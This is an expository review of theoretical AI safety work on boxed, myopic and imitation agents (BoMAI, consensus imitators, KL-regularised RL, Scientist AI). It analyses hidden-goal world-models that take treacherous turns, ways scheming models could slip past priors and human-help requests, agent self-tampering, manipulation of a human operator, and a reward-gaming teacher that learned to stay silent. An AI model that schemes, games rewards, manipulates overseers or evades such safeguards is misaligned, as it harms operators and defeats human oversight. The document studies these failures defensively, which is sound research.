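Whether any value of λ is both safe and useful depends partly on how much data the agent has. Suppose the earlier example also includes a coin model of 50 bits and 10 steps, and each of the other models gains one bit of evidence over it per episode. C needs about 50,000 episodes to beat the coin model when λ is zero, and a further 100,000 × λ episodes to overcome the penalty on its running time. Before about 55,000 episodes, no λ puts C first, because B leads C when λ is below 0.05 and the coin model leads C when λ is higher. After 60,000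 episodes, C leads for λ between 0.05 and 0.1, and after 150,000 it leads for λ up to about 1. If B+ is also in the class, C needs a λ of at least 5 to beat it, so no λ puts C first until almost 550,000 episodes.

Cohen and colleagues discuss how a designer might choose β from estimates. They cautiously suppose that a dangerous model can reuse 90% of the computation it spends on wrong guesses about the drug, and that the operator takes the drug half the time. The model's average slowdown is then one-fortieth of the steps needed to simulate the time between episodes. The designer also needs an upper estimate of how much longer the honest model might be than the dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the honest model may be shorter, but say that this "is not an assumption we are willing to put to the test".

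Suppose the honest model might be 100 bits longer and simulating the time between episodes takes a million steps. On these estimates, the slowdown is 25,000 steps, so λ must be above 100/25,000 = 0.004 for the running-time penalty to outweigh the extra length. But the honest model also has to simulate the time between episodes, so its penalty is at least 4,000 bits. Each bit of safety margin therefore adds at least 40 bits to the honest model's penalty.

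The penalty on running time delays learning. The agent sometimes lets a human explorer choose its actions, with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the total amount of this exploration. The limit is inversely proportional to the true environment's prior weight, so a 4,000-bit penalty raises it by a factor of 2^4,000. The actual delay could be far shorter. If the honest model gains one bit per episode over its fastest rivals, it makes up 4,000 bits in 4,000 episodes.

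Dai asked whether any β would make the agent both safe and intelligent enough to answer questions such as how to build a safe and unrestricted AI. He knew of no argument that such a β exists. Even if one does, finding it by trial and error is dangerous, because a wrong choice may give a hidden-goal model control. Cohen proposed starting with a very small β, which penalizes running time heavily, and raising it gradually. Dai replied that this still requires knowing roughly how wide the safe range is, since too large an increase could overshoot it.

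Christiano thought the penalty on running time needed to rule out reasoning agents would depend on the physics of the world. The more computation a world takes to simulate, the larger the penalty has to be. He saw good arguments for safety only in the limit where the prior penalises computation and ignores program length. Researchers have studied that proposal separately, using circuits.

Cohen then suggested keeping the heavy penalty on running time and adding a minimum running time. Once the agent has enough data for human-level performance to be possible, the designer excludes every model that uses fewer than s steps per episode. The designer raises s after each episode and stops when the agent performs at a human level. This removes the main advantage of crude models, their speed, because a coin model that must run for 100,000 steps is no faster than C. The method assumes that a hidden-goal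 model needs more computation than the corresponding honest one by at least some fixed factor, and s must grow by less than that factor each time.

In the invented example, the factor between C and B+ is 1.09. As long as the minimum is below 100,000 steps, C's speed can keep it ahead of B+ under a heavy charge. If the minimum jumps to 109,000, C must run 9,000 extra steps to remain in the class, and B+ leads it by almost 45,000 bits. The designer would therefore have to raise the minimum by less than 9% at a time and recognise human-level performance as soon as it appeared. Cohen said he needed to think more carefully about the method, and neither he nor Dai had an estimate of the factor for real predictors.

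## An agent with a memory penalty: the Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proof

Cohen and colleagues replaced the penalty on running time with a penalty on memory before publishing their proof in 2020. They call their agent BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. If one assumption about memory holds and the penalty is harsh enough, BoMAI almost certainly ends up planning with world-models that give it no reason to seek power outside its room. This is a narrower result than showing that its world-models have no hidden goals.

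### The sealed room and the mentor

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the remaining steps pass immediately with a reward of zero before the door opens.

The agent maximises only the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has entered every reward for that episode. Power over the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it maximises. An agent that maximised its lifetime reward, by contrast, could gain a great deal by taking over whatever supplies the reward.

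This reasoning requires that no information leaves the room during an episode. Cohen and colleagues sketch a room made of a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between the layers. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI plans with its most probable world-model. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead. The probability of this depends on how much the agent expects to learn. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum. The probability of calling the mentor therefore shrinks to zero, although the total number of calls may be infinite. For example,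 the probabilities 1/10, 1/20, 1/30 and so on have an infinite sum even though the sum of their squares is finite.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would, to within any small margin. They assume that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Its predictions then become accurate for both the mentor's actions and its own, and it chooses the plan that its model ranks highest. These results hold for any prior that gives the truth some weight and has finite entropy (finite average uncertainty), so the designers can choose one for safety.

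### Two accounts of where the reward comes from

The proof needs a memory penalty because the agent might adopt a world-model in which the reward is whatever the computer's memory later holds, not what the operator types. This memory model undermines the argument for the sealed room, because an episode's reward could still change after the door opens.

Suppose a good answer earns a typed reward of 0.8. A different text earns only 0.5, but it persuades the operator to set off events outside that end with someone changing the stored reward to 1. An agent that believes its reward is the number the operator types prints the good answer, while one that believes its reward is the number stored in memory prints the other text. Until someone tampers with the memory, only the prior can favor one model over the other.

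### Charging for memory during an episode

The prior separates them through the design of the machines that compute the world-models. Each one is a Turing machine that reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards to a third. It also has two work tapes, one unlimited and one with only ℓ cells. The machine alternates between two phases:

- During an episode, it reads actions and writes observations and rewards, but it can't move along the unlimited tape, so it has to work within the ℓ cells.
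- Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape, but it can't write any output.

A model's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, which is a penalty of λ = log2(1/β) bits per cell. Memory between episodes is free.

A model in which the operator's typing determines the reward has to simulate only the room during an episode. Nothing outside affects the room while the door is shut, so the model can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends and then compute what happened there. The memory model must write each reward during the episode, and that reward depends on what will happen outside later, so it has to fit both the room and the outside world into its ℓ cells. If the room and the outside world each take a billion cells and λ is 0.001, the memory model has a penalty of 2 million bits and the other model has 1 million.

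This prior does not penalise running time. A tape of ℓ cells can hold 2^ℓ different patterns, so a machine can compute for an enormous time during an episode without using another cell. Between episodes it can even simulate a civilisation without penalty, if the results it needs later fit into the ℓ cells. The memory penalty therefore allows the kind of precomputation that Christiano found in the first draft.

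In 2020 Cohen and colleagues left open how a model's weight depends on the machine itself. They specified this in their 2021 paper, where Cohen and colleagues also count the machine's internal states as memory. For a machine with S states, the memory and the weight are:

Space = ℓ + log2 S

w ∝ β^Space / (S² · N_S)

Here N_S is the number of different machines with S states. Picking one of them takes log2 N_S bits, so the prior penalises description length as well as memory. Counting states also penalises information that a machine stores in its internal state instead of on a tape. Doubling the number of states adds as much memory as one extra cell. Under the 2020 definition, a machine with enough states could have simulated the whole outside world while using almost no space.

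### The lemma, the assumption and the theorem

Let μ be a perfectly accurate world-model. By Lemma 1 in the 2020 paper, the agent eventually stops choosing models that need more memory than μ and never chooses them again, with probability approaching 1 as β approaches zero.

The proof combines all the models that need more memory than μ into a single weighted average, ρ. If one of them is the agent's most probable model, then ρ must also outweigh μ, because it has their combined weight. Each of them uses at least one more cell than μ, so lowering β makes ρ's prior weight as small as we like relative to μ's. Suppose μ starts with c times the weight of ρ. Then ρ can overtake μ only if it assigns the actual observations more than c times the probability that μ does. Since μ gives the true probabilities, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/c, or 0.1% if c is 1,000.

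The same calculation shows roughly how large the penalty must be. Suppose μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, each bit halves a machine's weight, and the designer accepts a 0.1% risk. Then λ must be about 1,010 bits per cell if some rivals use only one cell more than μ, but about 0.001 bits per cell is enough if every rival needs at least a million extra cells. The lemma doesn't give the designer a value for β, because it concerns only the limit.

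Lemma 1 makes the agent safer only if the dangerous models need more memory than μ. Cohen and colleagues assume that they do. Under their Space Requirements Assumption, with probability 1, for small enough ε, every world-model that is ε-accurate but not benign uses more space than μ. "ε-accurate" and "benign" both have exact definitions.

A model is ε-accurate after episode i if, under the agent's policy, the probability it assigns to every event from then on is within ε of the true probability. These events can span the infinite future, so even a tiny permanent error disqualifies a model. For example, if a symbol always has probability 0.5 and a model always gives it 0.501, a long enough sequence will almost certainly reveal the difference, so the model is not ε-accurate for any ε below 1. This strictness makes the assumption easier to accept, because the assumption covers very few models,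 but it also leaves out the rough approximations that an agent would use for most of a realistic lifetime.

The definition of "benign" starts with features of the real world, such as the number the operator typed. A world-model models a feature if, for every sequence of actions, its rewards have the same probabilities as the feature's real values. The world-model is benign if it models some feature that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. What the operator types during the episode meets this condition, but what the memory holds a week later may not. Cohen and colleagues added in 2021 that a model that isn't benign may model nothing recognisable. The intuition that a larger world takes more memory to model doesn't obviously apply to such a model.

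Theorem 5 combines these pieces. As β approaches zero, the probability that the agent plans with a benign model in every episode after some point approaches 1. The proof is by contradiction and uses three facts:

1. After some episode, the most probable model is always ε-accurate. This follows from a theorem that Hutter proved in 2009.
2. After some episode, that model never uses more memory than μ. By Lemma 1, this has a probability close to 1 when β is small.
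3. An ε-accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than μ. This is the assumption.

If the agent kept returning to models that are not benign, it would eventually return to one in an episode after the points in the first two facts. That model would be ε-accurate, so by the third fact it would use more memory than μ, which the second fact rules out.

### Memory and environment size in OpenAI Gym

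Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence about the assumption in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks with a public leaderboard. In September 2019 they took the agents that scored above the median and used neural networks. For each task they chose the agent that used the least memory, measured by the number of units in its widest hidden layer. They measured the size of a task by the number of variables in its state, and left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels. This left ten tasks:

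| Task | State variables | Width of widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger tasks generally have wider networks. But the two BipedalWalker tasks have the same number of variables, and their networks differ fourfold in width, so something other than size also matters.

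This evidence is very indirect. Programmers chose the networks' widths, which may be far greater than the tasks require. The networks also had to act well, which doesn't necessarily involve modelling the environment. The assumption compares a room with the same room plus the outside world, whereas the ten tasks are mostly unrelated. Cohen and colleagues say the next step would be to compare environments where one contains the other, but they found no data on this. They offer the table mainly as a sign that the assumption is testable. The 2021 paper uses the same data.

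### What the 2019 drafts assumed

Cohen first presented the agent in a 2019 post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. That draft combined a speed prior with the amnesia drug. Its proof assumed that a wrong guess about the drug wastes at least some computation, which Cohen called the Useless Computation Assumption.

Joe Collman, a commenter, objected that simulating the operator's later life could help a model understand his mind and so predict what he would type. An honest model might then do the same extra work. Cohen replied that the argument needed only some of that work to be wasted. Collman could still imagine a world in which none of it was wasted, because every detail of one possible future appeared somewhere in the other.

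A further assumption, first called Natural Prior and later No Grue, was supposed to rule out hidden-goal models like Dai's superintelligence. It depended on the disputed claim that such models are longer or slower than honest ones.

The published version needs neither the drug nor these two assumptions, and Cohen described its prior as "totally different, and much better". Simulating the outside world during an episode takes memory whether or not the simulation is useful, so Collman's objection no longer applies directly. But the new version has no assumption aimed at treacherous turns. A model that will mispredict the agent's observations is not ε-accurate, so the Space Requirements Assumption doesn't cover it. The proof relies on Hutter's theorem to remove such a model, which happens only after the evidence has counted against it.

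### A scheming model that never makes a false prediction

Observations might never rule out some scheming models. In the 2019 discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a world-model that makes false predictions only about actions the agent won't take. It predicts the true reward for any action the mentor might take, and for one other action that serves the model's own goal and earns at least as much as the mentor's best action. It predicts zero reward for all the rest.

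| Text the agent could print | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor's best answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A text that serves the hidden goal | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The best possible answer | 0.90 | 0 |

With these invented rewards, the agent prints the second text and receives 0.75, as predicted. It never tries the third text, so it never discovers that the prediction for that text is false. The result about matching the mentor still holds, since 0.75 is more than 0.70. Shah thought such a model might remain the most probable one forever. He also thought it might save computation, because it can dismiss unwanted actions without simulating them.

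Cohen answered that Shah had described a set of models, one for each way of choosing the action. If a model chooses actions for their effects outside the room, its rewards depend on outside events, and the assumption about wasted computation rules it out. If it chooses them in some other way, it is benign. He added that the prior counts only the computation for actions the agent takes, so dismissing the others doesn't reduce the count.

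Shah accepted that the assumption covered the models in Cohen's first group. He also explained that they had misunderstood each other because Cohen was asking whether a world-model could give the agent bad incentives, while Shah was supposing that the world-model itself had malicious goals and was manipulating the agent.

Cohen's answer is weaker for the published prior. A model could use the unpenalized memory between episodes to compute which text would best serve its goal, then carry only that text into the next episode. Its rewards would then match what the operator types if the screen shows an approved text, and would be zero otherwise. This feature of the room doesn't depend on anything the episode causes outside, so the model counts as benign even though it chose the text for its outside effects.

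The definition may even be too broad for its original purpose. A feature can be any function of the state of the world, so if the printed text has predictable effects on the computer's memory, some function of the text alone equals the memory's later contents. The memory model would then count as benign too. The definition as written doesn't exclude such artificial features, though Cohen and colleagues presumably don't intend to allow them.

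Lemma 1 doesn't depend on the definition of "benign", so it might exclude scheming models directly if they need more memory than μ. However, scheming adds less to a program's memory than to its running time. A program that first plans and then predicts takes the sum of the two running times, but it can use the same cells for both tasks. It needs only enough memory for the more demanding task, plus enough to store its decision. If the decision is a text of 10,000 bits, the extra penalty at λ = 0.001 is 10 bits, compared with a million bits for simulating an outside world of a billion cells.

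A harsher penalty could still exclude the scheming model. If that model needed only one extra cell, λ might have to be about 1,010 bits, as in the earlier calculation. An honest model that simulates the room in a billion cells would then have a penalty of about a trillion bits, and the agent would need an enormous amount of evidence before using it.

Dai had a different objection to the word "benign". Even with a benign model, the agent has a reason to manipulate the operator into giving it high rewards. He worried that it might persuade the operator of harmful ideas that the operator would later spread, even though their spread would bring the agent no reward. Dai also gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, the agent gets more reward by saying no, because the operator would otherwise leave and the remaining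 rewards would be zero. Cohen agreed that the proof guarantees nothing about what happens to the operator, and the later titles claim only that the agent is unambitious.

The 2021 paper proposes two variants meant to produce correct answers instead of merely convincing ones. In the first, two agents in the same sealed room argue for opposite answers, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. In the second, the agent's score depends on how well its messages help the operator predict events. Neither variant changes the prior or addresses scheming world-models.

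### Harm before the limit

Theorem 5 allows any finite number of harmful episodes. When Dai asked whether a simulated superintelligence could take control of the agent, Christiano replied that it could cause trouble finitely many times without contradicting the theorem. Each time it made the agent do something strange, its model would lose probability, so the trouble would eventually stop. But this assumes the agent can keep running after every episode, and a single successful takeover might prevent that.

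Christiano then asked why the proof needed special machinery. If the agent believes the memory model and tampers with its memory, the two models then make different predictions about what it will observe, and the wrong one loses weight. This can happen only a finite number of times, so with almost any prior the agent eventually stops acting on the false belief. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he concluded that Cohen was aiming for something stronger than the theorem. He doubted that the design achieved it, because other things similar to memory could cause the same problem.

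Cohen replied that Christiano's route to safety consists of trying dangerous actions until they fail. Cohen's own proof was supposed to correct the agent's beliefs about tampering without any test. The proof has this advantage against the memory model, since a harsh enough penalty could rank that model below μ from the beginning. The advantage doesn't extend to a hidden-goal model that uses no more memory than μ. The agent learns that such a model is wrong only when the model mispredicts, so in this case the proof relies on the trial and error that Cohen wanted to avoid.

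The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the agent. Cohen and colleagues note that every result in computer science makes this assumption. But the agent itself might tamper with the computer before it becomes safe, in which case the theorem would no longer apply.

Cohen suggested letting the human choose every action for the first E episodes. A large enough E would cover the period in which the memory model might lead. But the agent can't learn about its own actions while the human is in control, so its model would still need time to become accurate about them afterwards. Cohen argued that a model would have to be confused to be dangerous during this later period, like a self-driving car that makes a mistake. A hidden-goal model is a counterexample, because it can understand the world very well and still make a false prediction deliberately.

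In their papers, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the time before the limit. They expect the agent to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, because the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly, and to learn it well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible for the agent's ordinary beliefs. But the memory model also predicts zero reward after the door opens, so these demonstrations aren't evidence against it, and a scheming model can predict them as well.

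Dai asked for a bound on how long the agent would take to become benign, or on the damage it could do before then. Cohen doubted that the delay would be impractically long, but he had not derived a bound. He also couldn't think of a dangerous model that was likely to lead after the human's E episodes. He put little weight on this, because it had taken him months to notice the memory model.

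## What a description-length gap does to guarantees for Bayesian imitators

BoMAI relies on its prior to keep dangerous models from ranking first. A different approach lets hidden-goal models stay in the posterior, even at the top, and tries to make them harmless. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. The agent acts alone only to the extent that its leading models agree about what the demonstrator would do. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator to choose. Cohen and Christiano discussed this agent under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

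An imitator acts by sampling from its models' probabilities for the demonstrator's next action, without planning. A hidden-goal model therefore predicts the demonstrator accurately until it assigns a high probability to an action that would serve its own goal.

### Acting only where the leading models agree

At each step the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks its models by posterior weight, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose as evidence.
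2. It keeps a "top set". A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives, and it takes the action with that probability.
4. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator.

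In an invented example, the demonstrator handles a company's invoices. H is the true model of the demonstrator, G is a hidden-goal model that has matched H until now, and C guesses at random. Let α be 0.05. At the moment of G's treacherous turn, the models give these probabilities:

| Model | Weight | Weight ÷ combined weight down to this rank | Pay | Hold | Delete the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
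| G | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| H | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An agent that followed the most probable model would delete the records 98% of the time, and one that used the mixture would delete them 89% of the time. The consensus imitator never deletes them, because H assigns deletion zero probability. It pays or holds the invoice by itself 2% of the time and asks the demonstrator the other 98%. If the demonstrator pays, G's weight falls from 90% to 12% and H's rises from 9% to 84%.

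α can be too low or too high. If α were 0.005, C would join the top set, and the imitator would ask for help 37% of the time even on days when G and H agree. If α were still 0.05 but G outweighed H by 100 to 1, H would drop out of the top set, and the imitator would delete the records, as G predicts.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda ran a small simulation with about half a million models of a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations stop matching the demonstrator's habits. With α at 10^-14, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. This shows that an imitator can use a tiny α without asking for help too often. The simulation doesn't test the method against hidden goals, because every model in it recommends restaurants with fixed frequencies, so it can't take a treacherous turn.

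### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the class contains the demonstrator's true policy. Let w be its prior weight and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove five main results:

- With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is in the top set at every step.
- The cubes of the probabilities of asking for help, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).
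- If the true model always stays in the top set and α is below w, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. The cubed errors have an expected total of at most the previous bound divided by 1 − α/w.
- Under the same conditions, the KL divergence between what happens under the imitator and under the demonstrator grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average per step shrinks to zero.
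- If an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true model stays in the top set.

The last two results also require that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The first result has a short proof. The reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight starts at 1/w, and its expected value never rises, because the true model gives the correct probabilities. By a standard inequality, the chance that the reciprocal ever exceeds 1/α is therefore at most α/w. As long as it stays below 1/α, the true model has a weight of at least α and so belongs to the top set.

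The result about unlikely events is the closest to a safety guarantee, but its bound is very loose. With two possible actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about one in 10^7,300,000. In practice, the bound is informative about things the demonstrator would never do, for which it is zero.

### Where the prior enters

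The first guarantee is empty unless α is below w. A designer who accepts a failure probability of δ has to set α to about δ · w, and the limit on asking for help then becomes roughly:

24 · |A| / (δ³ · w⁴)

If each extra bit in the true model's description halves w, it also multiplies this limit by 16. A true model of 100 bits then gives a limit above 10^120, even before counting δ. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They also can't offer general guidance on estimating w, which the designer must do to choose α.

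They suggest that the worst case is often avoidable. If the demonstrator chooses the first N actions, the true model's weight may rise quickly, because each action is evidence against many of the other models. The designer can then treat the posterior at that point as a new prior with a much larger w. This works against ordinary wrong models but not against hidden-goal models, which match the true model on all N actions and so keep their higher weight relative to it. The gap in description length between the true model and the hidden-goal models therefore remains after this training.

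The same quantity appears when the Bayesian learner judges another agent's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) contains a bound on the true probability that an action does harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability is no more than the largest value, over all theories, of

(theory's posterior weight × harm probability under that theory) / (δ × prior weight of the true theory)

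If the true theory has a prior weight of 2^(−100) and δ is 1%, the divisor is about 8 × 10^(−33). A theory with a one-in-a-billion weight that predicts a one-in-a-billion chance of harm is then enough to make the bound useless, so a guardrail that relied on the bound would block almost everything.

### The 100-bit objection

Christiano raised this problem with Cohen in 2021. He thought it plausible that the honest model needs 100 bits more than a hidden-goal model. If the resources the method needs grow in proportion to the ratio of the two models' prior weights, that gap makes them about 10^30 times greater than with equal weights, which he called unworkable.

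Cohen expected the number of requests for help to grow only with the logarithm of the ratio between the hidden-goal models' total weight and the true model's weight, at least for a long time. Suppose that ratio is 2^100 to 1. If models holding half of the remaining hidden-goal weight mispredict at each request, the two weights become equal after about 100 requests. If each request exposes only one of 2^100 equally weighted hidden-goal models, it takes about 10^30 requests.

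Christiano doubted that competent hidden-goal models would expose themselves in large groups. Each would mispredict very rarely, probably less than once in any feasible training period, so a request for help would reveal few of them. He wanted a theorem about this step because the method's practical value depended on it. Cohen agreed but suspected that any such theorem would just restate his expectation as an assumption.

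Cohen also pointed out that one request is enough to interrupt the turn of a single hidden-goal model, even if that model has n times the weight of the true model. The number of requests grows linearly with n only if there are many such models and they turn at different times. Christiano answered that adding 100 spare bits to the shortest such model gives 2^100 models. Copies padded with meaningless bits would all turn together, so one request would expose them all. But Christiano noted that the spare bits could also be useful, and 100 bits are more than enough to specify a different moment for each turn.

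Cohen's other reply was that the models have no reason to spread out their treacherous turns. Some moments are much better for a turn than others, so many models will turn at the same ones. Spreading the turns out would help hidden-goal models as a group by exhausting the demonstrator's patience, but the model that turns early gains nothing from this.

Christiano then considered a billion competent hidden-goal models and an operator willing to answer a billion requests. He argued that the models can do at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows, because otherwise one of them would have missed an unprotected opportunity. Cohen replied that the imitator doesn't have to ration its requests in advance. The imitator asks because a model has mispredicted, so a hidden-goal model that knows the true model is in the top set also knows that its attempt to do harm will fail.

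Cohen seems right about this, provided α is low enough. The imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the true model gives it. A hidden-goal model can still distort the choice between acceptable actions, as Cohen acknowledged. In the invoice example, suppose G predicts "pay" with probability 0.2 and "hold" with 0.8, while H predicts 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator pays by itself 20% of the time, holds 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 50%. Overall, the invoice gets paid 55% of the time instead of 70%. G can't distort the choice indefinitely, because it loses weight whenever the demonstrator's answers count against it.

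Another participant imagined hidden-goal models that cooperate by matching the true model until it drops out of the top set, then all deviate at once. But matching the true model perfectly can't push it out, because the odds between them stay the same. Cohen thought that this never happens if α is low enough, and that the failure comes early if α is too high.

The 100-bit gap therefore affects the choice of α more directly than it affects the number of requests. To tolerate a gap of 100 bits with a 1% risk, α must be about 2^(−107). The imitator then needs about 107 bits of evidence against each ordinary wrong model before it can ignore that model, which might take only a few hundred requests. But if the gap is really 110 bits, the true model is outside the top set and the imitator has no protection. Christiano was uncertain about the gap by far more than 10 bits. If the gap favours the honest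 model, as Cohen expected, a much larger α would be enough.

### Simple behaviour that nobody has demonstrated

A hidden-goal model with a tiny share of the posterior is a minor problem for an imitator that samples its actions, because the imitator will almost never sample that model's choice. The model becomes a serious problem when another agent searches the imitator's probabilities for something to exploit.

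Companies create this situation when they fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good answers but penalising its KL divergence from a "base policy", a model trained to predict human text. The penalty is meant to prevent wildly inhuman actions by keeping the model close to human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this reasoning fails if the base policy is a Bayesian imitator instead of the trusted humans themselves.

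An example shows part of the reason. Suppose the trusted human never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule it out. The imitator is still a good approximation of the human. An agent that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the human, because the agent sometimes takes that action.

Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximises a utility function U and uses the universal prior's mixture as its base policy. Suppose an event E happens that has never happened before. For any target below the highest expected utility available, there is a policy that exceeds the target, and its divergence from the imitator is limited, apart from a constant factor, by:

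Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d

Here K(U) and K(E) are the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the utility function and recognise the event. The third term is the length of a program that outputs the target v multiplied by ξ, the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

For every model ν of the demonstrator, the proof builds what is in effect a hidden-goal variant, ν′. This program copies ν until E happens, then searches for a policy that exceeds the target and follows it. Since ν′ is at most Δ bits longer than ν and has made the same predictions so far, it has at least 2^(−Δ) times ν's weight. This holds for every ν, so models with at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight predict that the demonstrator will start maximising U as soon as E happens.

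If Δ is 20 bits, this fraction is about one in a million, so someone sampling from the imitator would probably never see the behaviour. But an agent with a divergence budget of 20 bits can adopt the behaviour completely, because the switch adds to the divergence only once. Ranking each honest model above its treacherous variant therefore does not prevent the behaviour in this setting.

More data helps very little. How long the imitator watched the demonstrator affects the bound only because the simplest event still to come gets more complex as simpler ones occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are absent from enormous datasets.

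### An agent that learned to say nothing

To look for the effect in a real system, they used Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral plays the student and is also the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, a separate program scores how positive the reply sounds, and the teacher receives that score, between 0 and 1, as its reward. Each conversation lasts 256 tokens (word fragments), and the teacher has a fixed divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation.

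The teacher learned to send empty messages because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns fit more rewards into the conversation. With the larger budget, most of the teacher's divergence occurred in the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral also predicted further silence. With the smaller budget, the same strategy was moderately successful. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the untrained base model's transcripts over the budget-20 teacher's in 89% of comparisons.

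A budget of 10 nats lets the agent concentrate on behaviour that the base model produces in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is opening up. If they are right, this simple behaviour is more likely under the base model than in real conversations, as the theorem would suggest.

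The experiment supports only part of the argument. The theorem relies on reward-maximising policies having short descriptions, but silence would be simple whether or not it maximised reward. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian, and nothing in the experiment shows that it contains a model with a goal. The results show that an optimiser can easily redirect an imitator towards a simple pattern that its demonstrators would rarely follow.

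As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the consensus imitator as the base policy. If the true model is in the top set, the consensus imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to the demonstrator. It gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take, so the agent can't take that action under any finite budget. But this again requires α to be below the true model's prior weight. The agent must also be able to stop and ask for help, and nobody knows how to approximate the consensus imitator well enough to test it on a language model.

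### Scientist AI and the penalty on hidden agendas

Several of the same researchers have proposed Scientist AI, a predictor that doesn't need access to a demonstrator (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part of it generates theories that explain the data, weighted by a Bayesian posterior that favours short theories. A neural network, the inference machine, then answers questions by approximating the average over those theories. The system has no goals of its own, and people could use it to check the actions of other AI systems.

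Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to think that theories with hidden goals would have little weight in the posterior. First, encoding a goal takes extra bits. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would reduce a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agent would presumably need many more. Second, the inference machine never has enough computation to do everything well, so a theory that requires it to plan a takeover would make worse predictions elsewhere, which would lower the theory's likelihood. They call this a double penalty but add that the threat needs more research.

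Cohen made the argument about bits in 2019. It may fail for the same reason if the shortest good theory is itself a reasoner with a goal. The argument about compute acts like a penalty on running time, so it counts heavily against a simulated civilisation but much less against a reasoner that uses little of its computation on its hidden goal.

The pressure from limited compute also weakens as compute becomes plentiful, which is in tension with the claim by Bengio and colleagues that Scientist AI gets safer with more compute. With unlimited compute, the system reproduces the exact posterior, and its safety depends entirely on which theories the prior favours.

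### Whether training finds a dangerous predictor

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the proposal in more detail. They turn each text in the training data into a record that someone wrote it, so that the predictor treats a human's goals as facts to explain rather than goals to adopt. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. After training, a guardrail withholds any answer if the predictor assigns too high a probability to it causing harm.

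Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would do too much harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, taken at the loss where this share is highest. C is the largest factor by which training raises that share. If R were 10^(−12) and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most R × C, or one in a billion.

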